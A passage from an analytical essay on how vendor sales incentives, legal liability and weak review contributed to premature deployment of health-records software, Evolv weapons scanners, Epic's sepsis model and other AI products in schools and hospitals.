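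The settlement also covered payments to customers. LexBlog reports that eClinicalWorks allegedly paid existing customers $250 to $500 for referring a new customer, showing a new customer around or acting as a reference, and paid more if the new customer bought additional software. One doctor allegedly received tens of thousands of dollars. A hospital that asks a reference customer whether a system works may therefore be asking someone the vendor pays to help sell it.

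Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), however, points out that the payments to references were modest, open and common in the industry, and that Delaney's original complaint hadn't mentioned them. A doctor who knows that a reference is getting $500 can discount the praise, which limits the harm.

Much larger payments in orthopaedics give some idea of the likely effect. O'Connor and colleagues report that in 2007 five makers of hips and knees disclosed payments of more than $198 million to 939 surgeons, an average of about $211,000 each. When payments fell sharply the following year, surgeons who lost them moved about 7% of their device use to competing companies. The effect was real but fairly small for so much money, which suggests that a few hundred dollars would rarely make a doctor recommend software they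 disliked, though it might well make a doctor who already liked the software talk about it more.

The government has since accused vendors other than eClinicalWorks of similar conduct. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against athenahealth alleged that between 2014 and 2020 the company treated potential customers to free trips to sporting events and paid existing ones thousands of dollars for referrals. Its *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) against NextGen Healthcare accused that company of making false statements and causing false claims for the same federal incentive payments. Neither complaint is a court's finding.

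### An alert with a sponsor

Practice Fusion, another health records vendor, gave its software to doctors free and earned revenue from other companies, including drug makers. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that it had sought and received nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for adding a pain alert to its software. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the alert, which was meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. The government separately alleged that Practice Fusion, like eClinicalWorks, had falsely obtained certification for its software.

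This case has the strongest evidence of motive, because the company admitted what the money was for. A doctor who saw the alert during an appointment would have taken it for medical advice. It is much harder to establish how many patients took opioids they didn't need as a result.

The opioid alert is a poor example of premature deployment, though, because it did what its sponsor wanted and more testing wouldn't have helped. It is relevant to AI because it shows that software that gives advice can serve someone other than the organisation using it, and that the vendor can arrange this long after the sale. A hospital that tested its message-sorting system thoroughly before signing would learn nothing about advice the vendor added the next year.

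In both settlements, the misconduct was company policy, so a rule about commission rates would have barely affected it. The English case BSkyB v. EDS, by contrast, depended on what an individual salesperson said to win a contract.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The device cases most closely resemble the sale of AI where a vendor earns more as the customer uses more. Intuitive's salespeople wanted more operations, just as an AI company's salesperson wants more tasks. Both know which safeguards slow the customer down and have some influence over the people who set them. A hospital that requires nurses to check every message the AI marks as routine limits how fast it can expand its use of the AI, and a salesperson on usage pay might well call that requirement "on the high side".

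AI mostly looks riskier than these products when premarket review is considered. The FDA reviewed the robot and the metal hips, if only lightly. An AI system that answers billing questions doesn't need the FDA's permission, and a hospital could later give it more dangerous work without any outside body examining the change. But approval can also make buyers less careful. In the survey by Dhruva and colleagues, 76% of doctors said that knowing a product met the FDA's standards influenced their decision to use it "a lot", and eClinicalWorks's customers had a certificate to rely on. A hospital that knows nobody has checked a system may be more willing to check it itself.

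AI products also change far more often. What a surgeon learns from 150 operations with a robot will still be useful next month, but a nurse who has spent six months learning which messages an AI system gets wrong may have to start again after an update. Updates also make mistakes easier to correct, because a vendor can repair software for every customer at once, while a patient with a bad metal hip needed another operation. The eClinicalWorks settlement made use of this by requiring the company to give customers updated versions free, tell them promptly about safety problems and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty.

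A seller who is present can both help and pressure the staff. A device representative watches the product in use, can stop a nurse from passing the wrong part, and sees at once when something goes badly. AI vendors send engineers to set up a system, but usually nobody from the vendor is there when a nurse reads its output. Their absence removes a source of both help and pressure. It also leaves fewer chances to refuse the product, because a device representative has to persuade a surgeon again for each patient, while one signature can put an AI system in charge of thousands of messages.

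Both former representatives told O'Connor and colleagues that surgeons or hospital staff needed representatives only because those using the devices hadn't learned to use them properly. One knew of a hospital that had banned representatives from operating rooms and trained its own people, who managed well. The hospital with the new AI system can also either rely on the vendor's staff or train its own. If only the vendor's staff understand the system, the hospital will find it harder to judge.

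Injuries from devices are also easier to trace. Bildsten saw the tear in Taylor's rectum during the operation, and everyone knew which machine, surgeon and hospital were involved. Even so, more than eight years passed before the state's highest court decided whom Intuitive should have warned. A company representative had said that Harrison's robot programme was very successful. To rebut this at the trial, Taylor's widow offered a list of 233 robotic operations with notes on complications, but the judge excluded it because the jury couldn't have told from the notes which complications were serious.

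Dhruva and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 3% of adverse events may reach the FDA, and surgeons told O'Connor and colleagues that hospitals don't usually track how devices perform. Scandinavian countries track artificial joints better, through registries that follow everyone who receives one. These registries work because each patient has a known implant and a date of surgery. To track the message-sorting system in the same way, the hospital would have to record which version sorted each message, keep the messages it marked as routine, and find out what happened to the patients who sent them.

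## AI sold into schools and hospitals, and how far selling explains the failures

Schools and hospitals have learned how AI products fail after buying them, much as surgeons did with the locking plate. Premise 3 of the argument about sales pay is that such systems arrived before anyone had shown they were reliable enough, and that selling helped to bring them in. The histories of Evolv's weapons scanners and Epic's sepsis model are documented well enough to test both claims, and they support the one about timing much better than the one about selling.

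### What Evolv promised schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Express. It uses electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people are carrying, and software estimates whether any of them is a weapon. Schools like it because pupils can walk in without taking off their bags or emptying their pockets.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of deceiving its customers. According to the complaint, Evolv had advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations.

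In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and its false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that means half of the people walking through trigger a false alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to stop about 500 every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff.

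Each of Evolv's claims may have been roughly true at some setting. On a low setting, pupils walk straight through, but some knives get past. Raising the setting helps guards find more knives but also makes them search a great many laptops. The complaint's main point is that Evolv advertised the speed of the low setting together with the detection of the high one.

The claim about labour matters because staff can cost a school far more than the detectors themselves. KSL reports that the Granite School District in Utah paid $280,000 to lease its detectors for four years and $250,000 a year for the security staff to run them. Over the four years, staff would account for nearly 80% of the $1.28 million total. A school that believed it could cut staff costs by 70% would have had a strong reason to buy, even from a vendor that charged far more than its competitors. EFF, a digital rights group that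 opposes this technology, says a typical Evolv contract costs five times as much as traditional metal detectors.

Schools also had what looked like external validation. A centre for spectator sports safety had tested Express, and Evolv told customers that the tester was "fully independent". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarised the FTC's allegations that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A careful school official who asked for outside evidence would have received this report and still not have learned how often the scanner missed a knife.

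Real figures from customers are scarce, but a public records request produced some from Dorchester County, Maryland. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that over seven months the county's scanners flagged 33,515 potential threats in 145,460 scans, and that staff confirmed 123 weapons. The scanners flagged almost one scan in four, with about 272 alerts for each weapon found. If each false alarm took a minute to clear, staff spent about four and a half hours on false alarms for every weapon. That is half the time the hypothetical scanner described earlier would have taken, but the scanners still fell far short of what Evolv had advertised.

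A trial in the New York subway had a lower false alarm rate. According to EFF, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms (about 4%), 12 knives and no guns. Sensitivity settings and the things people carry could both explain the gap between 4% and nearly 25%. A school that had relied on the subway's figures would have hired far too few guards. Neither set of figures includes how many weapons got through, which is what a parent would most want to know.

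Evolv (2024) replied that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The scanners do find guns, but schools needed to know how often, at which setting and with how many guards. Many bought the scanners before they had a trustworthy answer. Those schools deployed the technology prematurely, even if the scanners later performed well.

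### Schools that stayed

As part of the settlement, Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, and Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers (92%) stayed. Four of them had bought more scanners since the settlement. Schools that had run a pilot of 30 days or more before buying weren't eligible, so these 65 were the buyers with the least evidence when they signed. By the time they could cancel, they had used the scanners for a year or two.

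This is evidence in Evolv's favour, but it is weaker than it looks. All five customers that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. That suggests schools find it hard to remove a security system once parents expect to see it at the door, even after deciding against it.

The schools also had trouble judging what they had bought. Officials in Prince William County, Virginia, told their school board that Evolv's scanners had found no firearms in their first school year and that the number of other weapons had fallen by 72%. A board member called this a good return on the investment. Pupils who expected a scanner may have left their knives at home, but the number of knives found would also have fallen if the scanners missed most of them. To tell which happened, the county would need other data, such as the number of pupils hurt or caught with weapons inside the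 building.

Some schools tested the scanners themselves. The safety director of the Madera school district in California told Cera and Koppelman that he hadn't relied on the company's claims. He had law enforcement officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable". They found that some small knives got through on less sensitive settings, and he adjusted the sensitivity to suit each event. This testing demonstrated reliability on a small scale and probably took the district a day's work.

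He also said that Evolv had been open with him about the limits of the system. His counterpart in Niagara Falls called the company "nothing but forthright". Both comments count against a simple story in which commission leads every salesperson to hide the product's faults. (Hunterbrook, which published the article, has an affiliated investment fund that had bet on Evolv's shares rising. The named officials are still worth listening to, but a publisher in that position had little reason to look for unhappy ones.)

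Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Those customers could read about the FTC's case before they signed, so many buyers evidently want the scanners even when they know the criticisms.

### The hidden terms on Evolv's sales

A month before the FTC settlement, Evolv disclosed sales misconduct unrelated to weapons detection. A committee of independent directors had found that some sales, including sales to one of Evolv's largest resellers, came with terms that weren't in the contracts. Employees had kept some of those terms from the company's accountants, and the board's audit committee and the outside auditor didn't know about them either.

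A typical side term in such cases is a private promise that a reseller needn't pay until it has found a customer. The vendor can report the revenue at once, though the money may arrive a year later or never. Evolv first estimated that it had recorded $4 million to $6 million of revenue too early or wrongly. When it corrected its accounts for spring 2022 to summer 2024, the final figure was about $3.1 million (Evolv, 2025). That is small compared with its revenue of $79.6 million in 2023 alone, and most of it was real revenue recorded too early.

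AP's *Security tech company Evolv investigates sales misconduct, warning recent financials are unreliable* reported that Evolv's shares fell by 38% on the day of the first announcement. The finance chief resigned, and four other employees from sales, accounting and finance resigned or lost their jobs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Technology announces the results of its internal investigation*. The board also dismissed the chief executive, but said it had been reviewing the company's leadership for months before it learned of any problem with sales, according to ABC News' *Security tech company Evolv fires its chief executive*.

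The evidence doesn't connect this scandal to the missed knife or show that a dishonest sales force put bad scanners into schools. The side terms misled Evolv's accountants and investors about when money would arrive, not schools about what the scanner could find. A customer privately allowed to pay late or return scanners easily would have been better off.

The misconduct is more relevant to premise 1, that sales pay changes what sellers do. The software salespeople Larkin studied gave discounts to close deals in the quarter that suited them, and someone at Evolv offered terms that had a similar effect on timing. But the directors didn't explain in their published findings why anyone did this, or mention quotas or commission. Managers who wanted to show investors a good quarter would also have had a reason to offer such terms.

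Evolv paid sales commission, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows about $5.7 million of it recorded as an asset in June 2022. Companies often record commission on multi-year contracts this way and spread the cost over several years. Most of Evolv's customers sign for four years and can't cancel. A clawback for early cancellation would almost never apply to these contracts, so a salesperson could expect to keep the commission whether or not the scanner detected knives.

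The nearest thing to direct testimony about quotas is a pair of anonymous reviews on the *Evolv Technology* page of RepVue, a site where salespeople rate their employers. In April 2024, someone who claimed to work at Evolv complained of unrealistic sales targets, especially in education, and "a culture of desperation". In January 2025, a former employee made a shorter complaint about goals and pay plans. Nobody has verified either review, and unhappy staff are more likely to write one. Neither reviewer describes misleading a school. The reviews make it more plausible that quotas affected how Evolv's staff sold to schools, but they don't prove it.

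Evolv's directors don't seem to have treated the pay plan as the cause. The annual report's remedies include finance department approval of unusual terms, a requirement that sales staff certify what they have agreed, more training and a new head of revenue. Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026), which describes a deal to end shareholder lawsuits, adds more supervision of marketing and sales training. Neither list includes a change to quotas or commission.

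### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's software holds the patient records of a large share of American hospitals. One of its features uses a patient's record to score how likely the patient is to be developing sepsis, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using this model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large test of it. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

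Epic had told hospitals to expect an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, misreported the result as the model sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, and other outlets made the same mistake.

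According to the published counts, patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, catching 843 of the sepsis cases and missing 1,709, or two-thirds. It was therefore correct for roughly 80% of stays, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93%.

Doctors had already noticed most of the 843 cases the model caught. Only 183 were patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient they were overlooking. Wong concluded that the model sent alerts often "but only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice" (MedCity News, 2021).

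Differences in method could produce the gap between Epic's 0.76 and the Michigan team's 0.63 without anyone lying. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and excluded any score the model produced after a doctor had stepped in. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. That helps predict which patients will have sepsis on their bill, but an alert is no help when the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) quotes Karandeep Singh, who led the research, as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", though he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

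Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on. This argument has some merit for the number of alerts, which a hospital can reduce by raising the threshold. But changing the threshold can't improve the model's score of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account. To improve that score, a hospital would have to change the model itself.

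In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic changed its sepsis model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to depend less on doctors' antibiotic orders. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Later research supported that advice. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients who had several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that would benefit most from a good model.

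This was premature deployment on a large scale. Hundreds of hospitals had let the model interrupt their nurses and doctors before outsiders had published a large test of it. Such a test needed little more than old records, since Wong's team used only data that the hospital already held.

Selling played an unusual part here because the incentive went to the buyer instead of a salesperson. In 2021 STAT reported that Epic had paid some hospitals as much as $1 million for using a set of its features, which included predictive algorithms. The payments worked like a discount that a hospital could earn only by turning the features on. Like consumption-based pay, they rewarded use whether or not it did any good. They also make the hospital a worse judge of the features, because they give its managers a reason to set aside the suspicion that an account executive's commission would raise.

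Many hospitals would probably have used the model without the money. It came with software they already had from a vendor they depended on, and switching it on required no new contract and hardly any persuasion.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries as a system that would recommend cancer treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained it. In 2017, STAT's reporters found that IBM had published no study showing that patients did better when their doctors used it. According to internal IBM slides they obtained the following year, the specialists had trained it on invented patients, 635 of them for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM's experts and customers had found unsafe or incorrect recommendations. In the best-known example, from a test on an invented patient, it recommended a drug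 that can cause severe bleeding for a man who was already bleeding.

The slides dated from the summer of 2017, so some of IBM's managers knew about these problems while the company was still selling the product. They also included comments from a doctor at a Florida hospital that had bought it, who told IBM in crude terms that the product was no good, that the hospital couldn't use it for most cases, and that it had "bought it for marketing". A salesperson may well have encouraged the hospital to hope that the product would attract patients, but a hospital that buys a cancer system for that purpose has its own reason not to ask how well it works.

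### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In October 2025, software that searches security camera footage for guns mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff checked the alert and cancelled it. The principal didn't realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed the student, who was 16. Omnilert, the vendor, said the system had worked as intended, because it is meant to send possible threats to a person for checking.

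Omnilert was right that a person had checked the image and judged it correctly, but police still handcuffed a teenager. A test of the software alone would have counted one false alarm. To find the fault that mattered, the test would also have had to cover the staff, including how a cancelled alert reaches a principal. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, describes both this incident and another district where a similar system identified six real firearms, so the technology can be useful. Nothing made public about the Baltimore County case concerns how Omnilert pays its sales staff.

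### Causes other than sales pay

No public case directly shows a sales quota causing the premature deployment of an AI system in a school or hospital. The closest evidence is a set of emails in which Intuitive's managers told sales staff not to let the supervision of new surgeons get in the way, but those concerned a surgical robot. Direct evidence may be missing partly because pay plans are confidential, and the Intuitive emails became public only because a patient's family sued. But causes other than sales incentives could have produced every one of these failures.

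Investors and executives are the most obvious influences apart from sales commissions. In the first half of 2022, as restated in its annual report, Evolv spent $21.3 million on sales and marketing and $8.5 million on research and development, but its revenue was only $17.6 million. A company can spend that far beyond its revenue only while investors expect it to grow quickly. The claims that the FTC objected to were also in Evolv's marketing materials, which executives could read and correct. Paying every account executive a flat salary would not have changed those materials. Investors later sued too, alleging that Evolv had overstated to them how well its products worked, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse's summary of the case.

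Investor pressure and sales pay are not entirely separate explanations, because investor pressure reaches customers partly through sales quotas. Executives promise growth, divide it by the number of salespeople and set each of them a target. Comparing different pay plans at the same company, with the same investors, would show whether changing the plan reduces the number of untested systems put into use. The American bank that moved half its loan officers onto volume pay made such a comparison possible for loans, but no AI vendor has published anything similar.

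Evolv could approximate this test with records it probably already has of when each contract was signed, whether the school ran a pilot first, and roughly how often each scanner raises an alarm. If contracts signed in the last week of a quarter followed shorter pilots than other contracts, and the schools that signed them complained more, that would be good evidence that the quota was doing harm. If there were no difference, premise 3 would look much weaker.

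Evolv would have a reason to place scanners early however it paid its staff. According to its annual report, more customers produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Many AI companies reason the same way, often correctly. The first schools to install a system therefore help make it reliable for later ones, usually without anyone telling them so.

Buyers have their own reasons for wanting these products, and salespeople benefit from demand they didn't create. In Dorchester County, where the scanners stopped almost a quarter of the people who walked through, administrators emailed each other about the false alarms, and one wrote that "Doing nothing was NOT an option." After a school shooting anywhere in the country, a superintendent who has installed scanners can point to them when parents ask about safety. Evolv's growth strategy relies on this enthusiasm spreading.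 The company aims to win a few customers in a city and then use their referrals to reach other security officials there, who tend to know one another.

Regulators also didn't have to check how well any of these products performed in use before they were sold. Evolv's annual report contrasts airports and prisons, where the law typically requires equipment that meets technical standards, with "unregulated facilities" that want screening designed around the visitor's experience. Schools belong to the second group. A compulsory test that reported misses and false alarms at each setting would have exposed the trade-off in Evolv's claims before any school signed a contract. Singh drew a similar lesson from Epic's model and called for more oversight of clinical software, and for models that outsiders can easily test and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

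The lack of review is probably the best single explanation of why nobody stopped these systems, but it doesn't explain well why anyone hurried to install them. The way salespeople are paid, pressure from investors and eager buyers better explain the hurry. Strict review would reduce the harm an aggressive sales force could do.

Some professionals start using AI in high-stakes work without anyone selling it to them. Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024 and found that one in five used ChatGPT or a similar tool in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those users had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. Most of this use earned no salesperson a commission, and the practices had not tested the tools on their patients. A vendor may later sell them an enterprise version, which could be an improvement if it protects privacy better. Rules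 on sales pay would have no effect on doctors who choose to use a free chatbot.

### How quickly AI spreads where errors are dangerous

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there is a general rush to put AI into dangerous work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower than models improve. They expect it to spread even more slowly where errors can do serious harm, because organisations are cautious, regulators intervene and people hold back after seeing failures. They note that many systems for making predictions about people still use decades-old statistical methods. They cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of why caution is sensible. A complicated model can hide a mistake, such as treating a doctor's antibiotic order as a warning sign of an illness the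 doctor has already spotted.

Evolv's own figures fit this view well. The company estimated that its scanners could be used at about 700,000 entrances. At the end of 2024, five years after Express went on sale, it had about 6,100 scanners in use, less than 1% of that number. The small share of Microsoft users paying for Copilot at the start of 2026 also fits, although most of the work people do with Copilot is not dangerous.

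Epic's model fits less well. It had spread to hundreds of hospitals before the public learned of the failure that was supposed to make hospitals cautious, and by the time of the later study more than half of American hospitals used it. It could spread that fast because the hospitals had made the slow decision years earlier, when they bought Epic's records software. The hypothetical hospital that moves from billing questions to urgent messages would follow Epic's route rather than Evolv's.

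Slow adoption overall also doesn't determine which buyers go first. A vendor that has sold to 1% of its market may have sold to the buyers who tested the product most carefully, like the Madera school district, or to those who agreed most readily. A salesperson with a quarterly quota has a reason to pursue the second group, because a buyer who wants to test the scanner with every kind of weapon takes longer to sign.

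## When a sales claim makes the vendor legally responsible

Premise 4 of the argument about sales pay is that the harm from premature deployment falls largely on others, and the law makes the vendor pay for too little of it. A buyer can sue over the vendor's statements, and a patient or pupil injured by the product can sometimes sue too. Both kinds of lawsuit depend heavily on the seller's exact words.

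### From praise to fraud

Puffery is vague sales praise that the law treats as opinion because no reasonable buyer would rely on it. An express warranty is a specific statement about a product that becomes part of the bargain and binds the seller, even if the seller honestly believed it. A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to sign a contract. It is negligent if the seller took too little care to check the statement, and fraudulent if the seller knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

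The type of legal claim affects how much a buyer can recover. Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 for a message-sorting system that would be worth $500,000 if the vendor's statements were true but is worth only $100,000. For breach of warranty, a court would usually award the $400,000 difference between the value of the system promised and the value of the one delivered. For misrepresentation, an English court would try to put the hospital where it would have been without the false statement, by awarding the $200,000 it overpaid plus other losses the statement caused. The warranty claim would recover more in this example, but a fraud claim may recover more if the contract limits damages, because such limits often don't apply to fraud.

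If an account executive tells the hospital that the product is "transformative," the claim is puffery, because no test could show it to be false. "Highly accurate" is usually puffery too, though a court might disagree if the vendor's own tests had gone badly.

"98% accurate" is a statement of fact, but the hospital could still lose a dispute over what it meant. As with the school scanner, a system that never raised an alarm could be more than 98% accurate if emergencies are rare. The vendor could also point to a test set on which the figure was correct.

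"98% accurate on your records" is the strongest of the four claims for the buyer, because anyone with the records can check it and it can't refer to another hospital's patients. A salesperson who said it before the vendor had tested the system on those records would also be falsely implying that someone had.

Recent American rulings broadly follow this scale, though investors brought these cases, and the rules for investors differ from those for customers. In August 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a suit accusing the software company GitLab of overhyping its AI. According to Keystone, an economics consultancy, the statements at issue included "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers", and the court found them to be either puffery or predictions. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) adds that phrases such as "we believe" helped GitLab. It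 also describes a ruling that let claims over statements containing technical AI terms proceed past an early challenge, but not claims over plain-English versions of those statements, apparently because the court felt unable to judge the technical ones without evidence.

A vendor's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer a vague word like "transformative" to a specific figure like "98%", even though buyers learn nothing from the vague word. Some of the vendors that left error rates off their forms for local governments cited legal risk as a reason.

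Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what the seller knew. *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al* (McCormick, 2026), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, lists five elements: a false statement, knowledge that it was false or reckless indifference to whether it was, intent to make the other person act on it, justified reliance, and resulting loss. Kulak had lent $250,000 to Movado, a start-up whose phone app was supposed to analyse users' posture and movement. Movado promised a "fully autonomous exercise coach" in its slides. One founder, Keren-Or On, admitted under questioning that Movado had no working product at the time and that its automated platform was only a "vision".

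Her brother Itzik, who sent Kulak the slides, said that management had supplied the information and that he was "not a technical person". McCormick found that he had shown at least a reckless disregard for the truth. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the decision as a warning that Delaware courts won't always dismiss AI claims as puffery. But Itzik On was Movado's president. An account executive who repeats a figure from the company's brochure usually has some reason to believe it, and an honest belief, even a careless one, is a defence to fraud.

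### How contracts take claims back

The hospital's contract will probably contain several clauses that limit the vendor's responsibility for what the account executive said. In a disclaimer, the vendor gives no warranties beyond those in the document, and may add that the system makes mistakes and staff must check its output. An entire agreement clause makes the written contract the whole agreement, which usually stops the hospital from enforcing a promise made in a meeting. A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay, often to a year's fees, and another clause typically rules out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses.

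These clauses work partly because different people hear the sales pitch and review the contract. The head of patient services hears "98% accurate on your records", and the hospital's lawyer reads the contract a month later without knowing about the claim. If the lawyer did know, the hospital could ask the vendor to put the figure in writing, and would learn something if the vendor refused.

None of the clauses protects the vendor completely. English courts won't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. They also read entire agreement clauses narrowly, so a clause that keeps earlier promises out of the contract may still leave the vendor liable for earlier misrepresentations. Delaware courts are more favourable to vendors. If a business buyer clearly states in the contract that it has not relied on anything outside it, the courts will usually hold the buyer to that statement, even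 when the buyer alleges that a salesperson lied.

A vendor charging $500,000 a year can't insure every customer against every loss, and without a cap on liability it would charge more or refuse to sell to hospitals. But the cap also limits the vendor's incentive to prevent losses, because once the hospital's likely losses exceed $500,000, any further increase costs the vendor nothing under the contract.

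### BSkyB v. EDS

The best-known case of a sales claim overriding a liability cap began with Sky, a British satellite broadcaster that was losing too many customers. In February 2000, Sky announced that it would replace four old computer systems with a single customer management system within 12 months. It then spent five months collecting and judging bids, which left little time to build the system. The computer services company EDS competed against PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for the work. Joe Galloway, managing director of the relevant EDS business in Europe, led the EDS bid.

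EDS told Sky that it had properly analysed how long the work would take and could have the new contact centre running in about nine months. It also said it had the necessary people, had estimated the cost properly and would use proven technology. Sky signed a letter of intent in August and the main contract in November, with a budget of £47.6 million and a starting date of July 2001.

Nobody at EDS had analysed how long the project would take. According to SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), an account by two barristers, the judge found that EDS hadn't established what work was needed, planned its order or worked out how many people it would take. Galloway had simply given the date Sky wanted. In October 2000 he reworked the timetable in the same way, despite strong objections from his own staff. Deeth Williams Wall's *BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd & Anor* (2010) quotes the judge's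 finding that Galloway knew the new dates were "a marketing/sales ploy for the client".

The project missed its deadlines, and Sky took over running it in March 2002. Sky sued in 2004 and eventually claimed £709 million. By Sky's account, the system was complete in 2006 and cost about £265 million. The trial began in 2007 and lasted 110 days, with 70 witnesses, according to Mondaq's *The BSkyB and EDS litigation*.

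Sky lost most of its fraud case. In January 2010 Mr Justice Ramsey rejected the claims that EDS had lied about its staff, costs, technology and methods. He found that EDS had estimated the cost properly, so the estimate wasn't fraudulent even though the project ended up costing more than five times its budget. Only the claim about time succeeded, because EDS had told Sky about an analysis that Galloway knew didn't exist.

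That one claim was enough to take Sky's damages outside the contract's £30 million cap on EDS's liability, which covered breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation but not deceit. The court valued two of Sky's losses from breach of contract at a total of £65.1 million, and under the cap Sky would have recovered less than half of that. Another clause would have prevented it from recovering most of its lost profits. For fraud, Sky could claim what it had lost by not choosing PwC, including the benefits of having a working system years earlier. The court ordered an interim payment of £270 million, and in June 2010 the two sides settled for a total of £318 million, more than ten times the cap.

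The case is also famous for Galloway's perjury about his MBA. He swore he had earned it at a college in the US Virgin Islands, but the college was only a website. Sky's barrister obtained the same degree, with better marks, for a dog called Lulu. After that, the judge would not accept anything Galloway said without other evidence. Deeth Williams Wall, a Canadian law firm, thinks there would probably have been no finding of fraud without the perjury. That may go too far, since emails also showed that Galloway's colleagues didn't believe the dates. But most buyers who suspect a lie won't have such emails or proof of perjury.

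Most buyers also could not afford such a trial. In a later judgment on costs, *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited*, Ramsey (2010) put Sky's legal bill at about £49 million and awarded Sky 85% of its costs. The Utah school district that leased Evolv's detectors for $280,000 could not sensibly have brought a case like this, whatever a salesperson had told it.

Ramsey also found that the dishonesty was Galloway's alone and that EDS had not run a systematic fraud. Fraud doesn't require proof of a motive, so the case provides little evidence of how EDS's pay plan affected the bid. Galloway left in December 2000, a month after Sky signed, to start his own consultancy. Hewlett-Packard bought EDS in 2008 and settled the case for £318 million in 2010. A payment by a former employer's new owner, ten years after the sale, adds almost nothing to *ρ*, the loss a salesperson expects from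 an unsuitable sale.

Sky's managers also wanted to believe the dates, because they had promised their investors a new system within a year. Sky still won, because its managers' eagerness didn't excuse the vendor's lie. A hospital whose executives have announced an AI programme could be in the same position.

### Lawsuits against AI vendors

American courts have been more willing to let people sue AI vendors than to find the vendors liable. The most advanced case concerns Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections, often within minutes. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

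In 2024 the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed over to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, a June 2026 ruling suggests that vendors may not escape liability just because someone else makes the final decision. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2026 the court refused to order the release of two kinds of evidence that Mobley's side wanted (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so proving discrimination may be difficult.

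The agent theory depends on what the software does, not on what anyone said about it. But a vendor makes the theory easier to prove by selling its product as a replacement for the customer's own decisions. A claim like "It rejects unsuitable candidates for you" would help sell the product, but it would also be evidence against the vendor in court.

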